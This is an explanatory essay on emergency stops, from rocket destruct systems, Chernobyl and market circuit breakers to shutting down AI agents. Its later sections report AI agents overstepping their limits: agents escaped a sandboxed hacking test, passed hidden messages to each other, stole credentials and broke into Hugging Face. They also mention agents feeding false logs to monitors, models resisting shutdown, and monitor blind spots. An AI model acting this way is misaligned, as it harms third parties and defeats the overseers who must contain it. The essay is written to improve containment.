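The new system was needed on the second flight, that November. AmericaSpace's *SpaceX Achieves Successful First Stage Burn, Starship Separation in IFT-2 Test Flight* (2023) reports that the system issued a destruct command after Starship had separated from its booster. According to the fan-run Starship SpaceX Wiki, a leak had started a fire, the flight computers had lost contact with each other and the engines had shut down. The safety system still detected a rule violation, and Starship broke up at an altitude of about 150 kilometres.

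This is encouraging because the safety system worked while the flight computers were failing, as a separate stop is meant to. The charges also probably caused most of the destruction, since there is almost no air at that height to help break up the stage. But one success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%, and this time the system destroyed only the upper stage, not the whole rocket.

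### Signal, halt and end of harm

On the April 2023 flight, the command went out and the detonators fired, but the rocket stayed in one piece. Even when a system halts at once, the harm it caused may continue. Testers therefore need to check separately that the button sends its signal, that the system halts and that the harm ends.

| System | The signal arrives | The system halts | The harm ends |
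|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valve | The computer cuts the current | The valve closes fully and in time | The dangerous flow ceases |
| Trading program | The router receives the command | No more orders reach the exchange | The firm has closed its unwanted positions |
| Rocket | The detonators fire | The rocket breaks up | The debris lands without hurting anyone |

Suppose the signal arrives in 99% of cases, the system halts in 97% of those, and the harm ends in 95% of those. The stop then works only about 91% of the time, but a firm that tested only whether the signal arrives would report 99%.

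To test all three, a brokerage could connect a copy of its trading system to a simulated exchange and feed it runaway orders. An observer would record when someone pressed the button and take the time of the last order from the exchange's log, because the trading system's own screen might be wrong. A router trading at Knight's pace would make about 4,500 more trades if it took three seconds to halt. The staff would then practise closing the unwanted positions, and the observer would record how long that took and how much it cost. The brokerage should repeat the test with one server set not to respond to the stop command.

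Few proposals for AI kill switches go into this much detail. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji advise policymakers to ask how a shutdown will be evaluated and verified. Halting one program may not stop an AI agent if copies of it are running on other computers.

The hardest part of an emergency stop can be confirming that the harm has ended. In 2011 officials in California destroyed an unarmed missile that had flown east over land instead of west over the Pacific. Nobody was injured, but Burton Catledge, a retired Air Force colonel, recalled that they could not confirm whether anyone was in the area where the debris fell. When two Starships exploded in 2025, the debris forced air traffic controllers to close airspace with little or no warning. ProPublica found that one plane, with 283 people on board, ran low on fuel.

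## When is stopping itself dangerous or costly?

An emergency stop can create new dangers, such as debris from a destroyed rocket. It can also leave a system in a worse condition, cut off people who had nothing to do with the fault, or hasten the investor panic that regulators wanted to prevent. Operators who know this may hesitate to stop the system.

### Where a stop leaves the system

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can stay without doing further harm while people work out what to do next. The safe state for a gas tank's shutdown valve is closed, and a spring can hold it there indefinitely. An airliner has no safe state until it is on the ground. If its autopilot fails over an ocean, someone or something may have to keep flying it for hours. Aircraft designers therefore provide fallbacks, such as a spare computer, simpler control rules or the pilots, rather than relying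 on an off switch. On Air France Flight 447, the pilots were the fallback, and they lost control of an aircraft that could still fly.

Stopping a trading program between two paired trades can also be costly. Some programs buy shares and sell index futures of the same value, so that a fall in the market causes almost no loss. If a brokerage halts such a program after it has bought $50 million of shares but before it has sold the futures, a 2% fall costs the firm $1 million. Letting the program finish both trades would be safer, unless the program itself is malfunctioning.

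### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, an engineer at the Chernobyl nuclear plant pressed the emergency shutdown button during a test of whether a turbine could keep powering some of the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The button drove neutron-absorbing rods into the reactor to end the chain reaction, but the rods first strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised account by the UN's nuclear agency, explains how inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor could raise its power. A length of graphite hung below each rod. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod moved down and the graphite pushed the water out, the reaction there sped up. The rods needed 18 seconds to go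 in fully, but in calculations that a Soviet commission cited, the reactor's power rose several tens of times in about five seconds. The commission thought that bursting fuel channels then jammed the rods about halfway in.

The surge was so dangerous because operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods to keep the reactor running at low power. They had the equivalent of eight rods left in the core, when the minimum was 15. They probably didn't know this, because the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to work out the figure and stood about 50 metres from the controls. They also thought the minimum mattered only for keeping the power evenly spread.

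Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the effect in 1983. The reactor's chief designer told the other plants and promised design changes, but made none. Apparently many people believed the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

The Soviet commission concluded that pressing the button started the accident. The IAEA's advisers more cautiously wrote that the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor", but that a pump failure or a broken fuel channel could have caused an almost identical accident. On either view, the emergency stop was unsafe when the reactor was already unstable. A test in which the rods dropped normally from a safer position would not have revealed this. Engineers should therefore test a stop in the unusual conditions in which people might need it, using a simulation if the real test is too dangerous.

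### Stopping a car in traffic

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres), further harm it would have avoided by staying where it was.

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car still or pulled it out of traffic, depending on where and how hard the car had been hit. Pulling over is often sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that in one crash the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its choice of safe state therefore depended on an incorrect assessment of the crash. Cruise updated the software and said the new version would have kept the car still. NHTSA, the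 US road-safety regulator, later made Cruise pay $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, two of which had left out what happened after the impact.

Staying still can cause trouble as well, especially if many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, leaving cars waiting in the road for an answer.

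*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a hearing cited Waymo's own data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some cars must have stopped more than once, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, fewer than the 1,500 or more stalled cars described in some reports. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

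KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That may be enough when requests for help are spread out. But if 1,000 cars in one city requested help at once and each request took a minute, the 70 operators would need about 14 minutes to answer them all, even if they handled no requests from other cities. Waiting for confirmation is safe when a single car needs help, and it had worked for Waymo in smaller power cuts, but the company had not allowed for a fault that would make a whole fleet need help at once.

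Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It has since given the cars more information about power cuts, so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less help. These changes may not be enough, since KQED reported another breakdown in Waymo traffic on 4 July 2026.

### Where to set the threshold

A firm that makes a stop more sensitive will usually catch more faults but also halt a healthy system more often. It can compare settings by their expected cost:

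yearly cost = false stops × cost of each + faults × share missed × loss from each

Suppose a brokerage has a monitor that halts its trading program when orders look abnormal. A false stop costs $20,000 in lost business, a missed fault costs $5 million, and a fault occurs once every two years.

| Setting | False stops a year | Faults missed | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 100 | 1% | $2,025,000 |
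| Moderate | 10 | 5% | $325,000 |
| Insensitive | 1 | 20% | $520,000 |

The moderate setting is the cheapest. Switching to the sensitive setting would add $1.8 million in false stops and save only $100,000 in missed faults. But if a missed fault cost $460 million, as at Knight Capital, the sensitive setting would be the cheapest, at $4.3 million a year compared with $11.7 million for the moderate setting and $46 million for the insensitive one.

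This assumes that staff leave the monitor switched on. On the sensitive setting, only about one stop in 200 responds to a real fault, and traders who lose business to false alarms twice a week may try to bypass the monitor. If they bypass it half the time, the firm misses about half of its faults. With losses as large as Knight's, the firm's expected cost rises to about $117 million, far more than with the insensitive setting.

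### Halting a stock market

Stock markets are a good place to study the side effects of stopping, because prices and orders show what traders did before and after a halt. In October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by more than 20% in a day. In 1988 American exchanges introduced *market-wide circuit breakers*, which pause trading in all shares after a large fall. Regulators wanted to give investors time to gather information instead of selling in panic. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that the breakers halted trading only once before 2020, in October 1997.

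They therefore played no part in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when futures on the S&P 500 share index fell 5% in under five minutes. A narrower automatic stop at the exchange operator CME paused trading in those futures for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased and prices stabilised. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. CME was praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline supports its account. Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider, so the pause probably worked largely by giving trading programs time to send new orders.

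Halting trading on one exchange can worsen a disruption if trading continues elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares that day while its competitors did not. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, regulators suspected that this had added to the disruption.

In 2012 the exchanges revised the rules for market-wide trading halts. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20% rule applies.

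China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% in either direction in an index of large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The breaker closed the market on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January. The second time, the index reached the 7% limit one minute after trading resumed, according to the German broadcaster DW. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying that its negative effects outweighed the positive ones (China Daily, *China suspends stock market 'circuit breaker'*, 2016).

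The limits on China's circuit breaker were too tight for such a volatile market. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, notes that they would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015. The limits were also so close together that, after the first halt, an investor who wanted to sell knew that another fall of two percentage points would shut the market until the next day. In America the gap between the first halt and a full closure is 13 points. Investors also had another reason to sell, because a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices take longer to adjust to new information.

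**America in March 2020.** As the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the 7% rule halted American trading four times in ten days.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the shares in the index had begun trading normally. The exchanges reviewed these events with advice from large trading firms and concluded, in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), that the halts had apparently calmed the market without causing harm. The closing prices don't show whether this is right, because the index ended below the 7% trigger on three of the four days but might have fallen further without a halt.

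### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Traders have long suspected that a circuit breaker attracts prices towards its threshold, which economists call the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. Investors can't sell during a halt if bad news arrives, so holding shares becomes riskier as a halt gets closer, and some investors sell early. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer and gives others a reason to sell.

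In S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased as the market approached a circuit-breaker threshold, as the model predicted. However, large falls tend to make markets more volatile even without a breaker, which weakens this evidence.

By contrast, the WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts and that prices stabilised afterwards. The WFE has an interest in this result because its members run circuit breakers. It also studied only four halts, three of them within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a magnet effect to show. An approaching halt probably does speed up some selling, but nobody has shown that the effect is large when thresholds are as wide as those in the US.

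Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey that regulators should set wider thresholds in more volatile markets. He would also prefer that they look for direct signs of disorder rather than rely on prices alone. He saw no obvious signs of disorder in March 2020 and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. His advice also applies to AI agents. A spending limit could stop an agent on a busy day when nothing is wrong, while a limit on repeated payments to the same account would check more directly for a fault.

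Markets also need a plan for starting again. While preparing for a test in 2019, American exchanges found that they planned to reopen differently after a 20% fall closed the market, and they agreed on a common procedure. Since October 2020, index futures have resumed trading five minutes before shares after a 15-minute halt, so that traders have some recent prices to go by.

### Who dares to stop?

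A person deciding whether to press the button can use the same costs as the brokerage did for its threshold. If stopping costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it is worth stopping whenever the probability of a real fault, *p*, satisfies:

*p* > *C* / *L*

If a stop costs $20,000 and would prevent a $5 million loss, stopping saves money on average when the chance of that loss is above 0.4%, or one in 250. An operator who follows this rule could stop the system unnecessarily in well over nine cases out of ten and still save the firm money.

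Few operators would feel safe with that record. A false stop visibly loses business, and nobody can be sure what a justified stop prevented. If managers blame an operator 20 times as severely for missing a fault as for a false stop, the operator does best to wait until the chance of a fault is about one in 21, nearly 12 times the level at which the firm would want to stop. A firm can correct this by writing down when to stop, giving the operator the authority to do it, and charging the cost of false stops to a central budget instead of the operator's desk.

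Senior people hesitate too, as Chinese officials reportedly did before a rocket crashed near a village in 1996. Cruise kept its driverless service running for more than three weeks after its car dragged the pedestrian, and paused it on 26 October, after California had suspended its permits. That day it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If its cars had driven a million miles before the pause, the chance of another such collision would have been about 1% to 10%. But Cruise had no such estimate for most of that time, and a company has more reason to pause when it doesn't yet know how dangerous a fault is.

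Toyota is the best-known company to have made stopping routine. A worker on its assembly line who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, which lights a sign and calls a team leader. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, and workers can ask for help without being sure that something is seriously wrong. Because workers use the cord often, they also know that it works.

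An assembly line is easy to pause because a half-built car can wait. Firms whose systems are harder to halt can still stop them in two steps, as assembly lines do. A trader who suspects a fault could press a button that holds new orders for 30 seconds and calls a supervisor, who then either releases the orders or halts the program. Pressing the button takes much less courage than ordering a full shutdown. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the hold should continue, provided that is safe.

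Someone also needs the authority and the means to undo a stop. In the San Francisco power cut, firefighters could ask Waymo to move a stalled car, but KQED reports that one emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. From July 2026, a California law required companies like Waymo to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

### Shutting down an AI service

Many firms may use the same AI model, so a stop at its provider can interrupt all of them at once. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world, and advises organisations to plan for one. An insurer that uses one model to answer customers, sort claims and write software would lose all three together. Its staff could do some of the work by hand, but only if enough of them still knew how. A second supplier would help only if it used a different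 model.

Suppose a provider serves 10,000 firms, each of which loses $2,000 for every hour without the service. A full shutdown costs them $20 million an hour, while blocking one misbehaving customer costs $2,000 an hour. The full shutdown could still be worth it if a fault has a 10% chance of spreading and doing $1 billion of damage, because the expected loss is then $100 million, the same as the loss from a five-hour shutdown.

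Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt an incident. Disconnecting one chip does much less collateral damage than disconnecting a data centre. They think a broader stop may be justified in a more serious incident, such as an AI agent escaping from a contained environment.

A provider or its customers can take several measures short of a full shutdown, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the US also covers partial shutdowns.

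| Measure | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The system takes fewer actions per minute | One action may be enough to do the harm |
| Restrict | The system can't delete files or make payments, for example | Someone has to know which actions are dangerous |
| Fall back | An older version takes over the work | The older version may have the same fault |
| Suspend | The system does nothing until someone restarts it | All its users lose the service |

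Throttling gives people more time to step in. If an agent sends 600 e-mails a minute and its supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a mistake and stop it, 6,000 wrong e-mails go out. At ten a minute, only 100 do. But an agent deleted PocketOS's database with one command, so throttling would not have helped there, though restricting the agent's permissions would have.

Reverting to an older version can make things worse. When Knight's engineers returned seven servers to their older code, they spread the fault to those servers. An older AI model may also lack the computing capacity to handle all users' requests, or fail at tasks that users now give the newer one. A provider can check for both problems by regularly sending the older model a small share of current requests, then sending it more at a quiet time to see how much it can handle.

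Trying the mildest measure first takes time. If staff need three minutes to apply each measure and see whether it has worked, they will not start the fourth, suspension, for nine minutes. That delay is acceptable for a fault that wastes $100 a minute. If a fault could do irreversible damage within five minutes, they should suspend the system first, provided it can stop safely, and then restore the harmless parts one at a time.

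## Can AI agents be stopped across the computers they use?

Suspending a model at its provider stops an agent only if everything the agent has started depends on that model. Unlike a lathe, which has one motor and one power cable, an AI agent usually consists of a model in one data centre, a program elsewhere that carries out the model's instructions, and accounts with other companies. It can start programs on other computers, create new accounts and leave passwords where other agents will find them. Some of those computers may belong to firms that have never dealt with the agent's developer.

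Suppose a company's agent rents a server and starts a program on it that sends customers an e-mail every minute. If the company shuts the agent down, the e-mails will keep going out. To stop them, someone has to find the server, and the only record of it may be in the agent's log.

An agent is harder to stop if it has been copied, because staff have to stop every copy. If they have a 95% chance of stopping each copy, independently of the others, they have only a 60% chance of stopping all of ten copies (0.95¹⁰) and an 8% chance of stopping all of fifty. The number of copies may also grow while people are deciding what to do. If every copy makes another one each hour, one agent becomes 64 in six hours.

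### Who can stop an agent

Feldgoise and colleagues, in an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), use the term *intervention owner* for whoever has technical control over a particular stop. The owner is often someone other than the model's developer, such as a network company that can block an internet address or a cloud provider that can disconnect a chip. Before anyone can order a stop, they need to know where the incident is coming from, who owns a control that would halt it and how to reach that owner.

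The right control also depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block that customer's access, but blocking a customer does not stop an agent that has left its test environment without the provider noticing.

At the narrowest level, an operator ends a single session. Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that Salesforce sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account. It also blocks the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems. Salesforce says the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of credentials the product controls.

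*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes six steps, each more disruptive than the one before.

| Step | Who would act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer or the firm using the agent | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the agent and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials nobody knows about |
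| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its systems |
| 5. Force network companies to cut the connection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
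| 6. Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

In their imagined example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates extra credentials under the firm's own billing account, so nobody has a complete list of credentials to revoke. The model's developer can't shut the agent down, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted version. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong, because the agent is supplying false logs.

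If each of the first five of the six steps failed 20% of the time, independently of the others, all five would fail together about once in 3,000 cases. But false logs could defeat several steps at once, since the firm, the cloud provider and the data-centre operator might all rely on them. Colgan and colleagues point out that an agent working against its overseers would try to make the steps fail together. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, and *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) lists self-preservation among the warning signs that researchers have found in advanced models.

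Another proposal would build the stop into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that engineers would need to make them harder to bypass. A chip with a 30-day licence could run for up to 30 days after the authorities refused to renew it. One-hour licences would stop chips much sooner, but a fault in the licensing system could then halt every healthy chip within an hour.

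### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough, and that the grid is at best a weak backstop. Even with clear legal powers, officials would still have difficulty because engineers design data centres to survive power cuts. Storage inside the newest servers responds within milliseconds and battery systems in under a second, according to Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*. Diesel generators can then carry the load for much longer.

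The Brown paper cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They are probably the two mentioned in ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. In the larger one, a power line outside Washington went down and data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup within about 30 seconds. The other, in 2024, was half that size.

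Suddenly disconnecting data centres can also endanger the grid. According to a Reuters report summarised by C3, an American conservative climate group, data centres left the grid to protect their equipment. The surplus electricity forced the grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion Energy to cut power plant output to stop blackouts spreading across the region. A government that cut off several large sites at once could cause the same problem while the AI kept running.

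Some sites will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that 12 projects, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts, plan to use on-site power as their main supply. When the gas turbines failed at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia, it ran on diesel generators for 24 hours.

Cutting a data centre's grid power is mainly useful against an operator who refuses to shut it down, and that operator will start the generators. Officials could order the generators switched off too, but an operator who obeyed that order would probably also shut down the data centre when asked, so cutting the power would be unnecessary.

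The case for electricity as a control is stronger for very large sites. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that a site drawing hundreds of megawatts is hard to move because it needs land, cooling, transformers and permits, whereas models can be copied and chips can be smuggled. Energy controls are also useful as a backup because they fail for partly different reasons than software controls. The argument seems right for the sites that train the largest models. However, running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped agent could use smaller sites that are harder to find.

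### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a hacking test. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents could get software packages from a service called Artifactory, and they found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Most of what outsiders know about the response to the break-in comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

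The agents attacked Hugging Face, without being told to, because they were looking for the answers to the test and inferred that the company might host them. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw some of this activity |
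| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory, which went down | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and found Hugging Face users' credentials | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production servers | Hugging Face cut off their access |
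| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |

Stopping one agent would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face. The research group METR counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 that exchanged messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran on two different models.

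OpenAI had a good chance to stop the agents on 27 June, two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's servers. The responders correctly traced the alert to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They still advised that nobody needed to stop the test. It's hard to judge why, because the company's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Outside reviewers can't explain the decision either, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

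On 5 July OpenAI took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and early the next morning it started a rebuilt version. About 47 hours later the agents got back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had closed the route they used before, but it ran the tests again with the same impossible tasks and a model that had been trained while agents were using the message board. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the messages were.

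### What stopped the agents

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) recounts that Hugging Face stopped the break-in on its own systems by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and had reported the attack to the police before it found out. Hugging Face could revoke credentials and close connections, but only OpenAI could shut down the models, and OpenAI did not know that it needed to.

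OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, concerned its own network. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these to disable the tool, but a monitoring tool is not properly separate from the system it monitors if the agents can read its credentials.

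The clean-up took much longer. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, they shut down a version they had missed.

Some of the trouble came from what earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a stolen signing key and some code in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the agents that stole the key would not have prevented this. Agents had also obtained access tokens valid for a year and started a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. To stop a group of agents completely, staff therefore have to find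 the keys, accounts and programs that would outlast them.

This case was easier than the one in the Brown paper in one important way. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents copied the models to outside computers. OpenAI could still stop new commands by shutting down its models, without having to close a data centre or cut its power.

The two companies took a week to connect what they knew. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer asking about its own data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

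Other developers were slow to notice similar incidents. Nolan (2026), in *AI lab's safety systems are falling behind*, reports that Anthropic's agents hacked three companies in April without Anthropic knowing at the time, and that a Meta model exploited a flaw at another company during a security test. Both developers said the models had internet access because Irregular, the outside firm running the tests, had misconfigured them. Irregular's chief executive said that people found the incidents through deeper analysis of the records afterwards, not from an alarm.

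### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has since connected automated monitors to a staff alert system. The monitors check the agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, such as attempts to get round security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. It then expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

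The rule makes stopping the default when people are unsure. If it had applied to the alert on 19 July, responders would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. A pause that took effect at once would therefore have prevented the theft.

The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because the responders had no doubt that the activity was real and thought it could go on. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a lot of alarming behaviour is part of the test, and a responder could call an alarm false for that reason. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, which could help if it includes any unauthorised contact between agents, whatever the test.

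An hour can also be too long. On 11 July the agents first got a Hugging Face server to disclose live credentials, and 26 minutes later they posted them on their message board. If the monitor had reacted only to that disclosure, and staff had taken the full 30 minutes to notify someone and another 30 to decide, the pause would have come too late. The alarm needs to go off when the agents first reach the internet.

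OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert, and Axios reports that the company wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Automatic shutdown suits internal tests because pausing them doesn't cut off any customers. A needless pause probably does far less harm than a breach, so the company can tolerate many of them. Staff may still grow tired of alerts if nearly all are harmless, and OpenAI has not said how many severe alerts it receives.

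OpenAI is also adding limits that don't depend on a person responding to an alert. High-risk tests will run behind two separate layers of network isolation, and the company is adding controls to keep the tests from changing their own network boundaries. The second layer adds the most protection if no single flaw can defeat both.

The thirty-minute clock starts only if the monitor catches the problem. Anthropic ran one of its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that the monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. If it had an independent 50% chance of catching each attack on each run, it would miss a given attack all ten times in only about one in 1,000 cases. The 20 missed attacks show that the failures were not independent, so running the same monitor repeatedly adds much less protection than independent checks would.

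### Replaying a past case

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it does not explain how it worked this out. The obvious method is a replay, in which engineers run the new monitor on saved records of the old tests. A replay can show that the records contained evidence of the problem early enough and that the monitor detects it. This is a sensible minimum, because a monitor that missed the incident that led OpenAI to expand it would be hard to trust.

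The replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident. It was no longer a fair test, because OpenAI had improved its methods for finding this sort of behaviour after studying what the agents had done. The researchers at SickKids had the same problem after repairing their kidney model, so they ran a second trial on new scans. Even in a fair trial, one success would prove little, because a monitor that raised the alarm about every test would also pass. Engineers therefore also need to run the monitor on thousands of ordinary tests and count the false alarms.

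A replay of saved records also can't test how people respond to an alert. OpenAI's staff had already received one two weeks before the breach, and the tests continued. Another alert the day before the breach would have helped only if someone had then stopped the agents. The records can't show whether anyone would have done so, or whether other agents would have continued with credentials already on the message board.

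OpenAI could run an unannounced drill to test how quickly it can detect and stop an escaping agent. At three in the morning, someone who did not build the monitor could plant a harmless imitation of an escape in a live evaluation. An observer would record when the alert arrived, when someone ordered the pause, and when the last of the agent's processes and credentials stopped working.

### Containment plans and exercises

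There is little public evidence that AI companies have tested their plans for a serious incident. In August 2026 Guidelight, a nonprofit founded by Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, assessed public documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Nolan reports that all five were weakest at preventing and containing unintended behaviour, and that most offered little evidence of detailed, tested containment plans. Anthropic and OpenAI did best overall, and Google had the most detailed plans for future controls.

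Guidelight assessed only what the companies had published, so a low mark could mean that a company is secretive rather than unprepared. Its assessment also came out before OpenAI's technical report, which described the thirty-minute rule. But OpenAI's conduct in July supports Guidelight's general finding, because the company was slow to contain the agents even after receiving alerts. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had made a similar complaint a month earlier, questioning the industry's reliance on reading models' reasoning and internal workings because "detection is not prevention".

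A year before the breach, Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The decision on 27 June 2026 is an example of what can happen without them. The researchers also warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They advised developers to define how staff should escalate problems and to hold regular training exercises.

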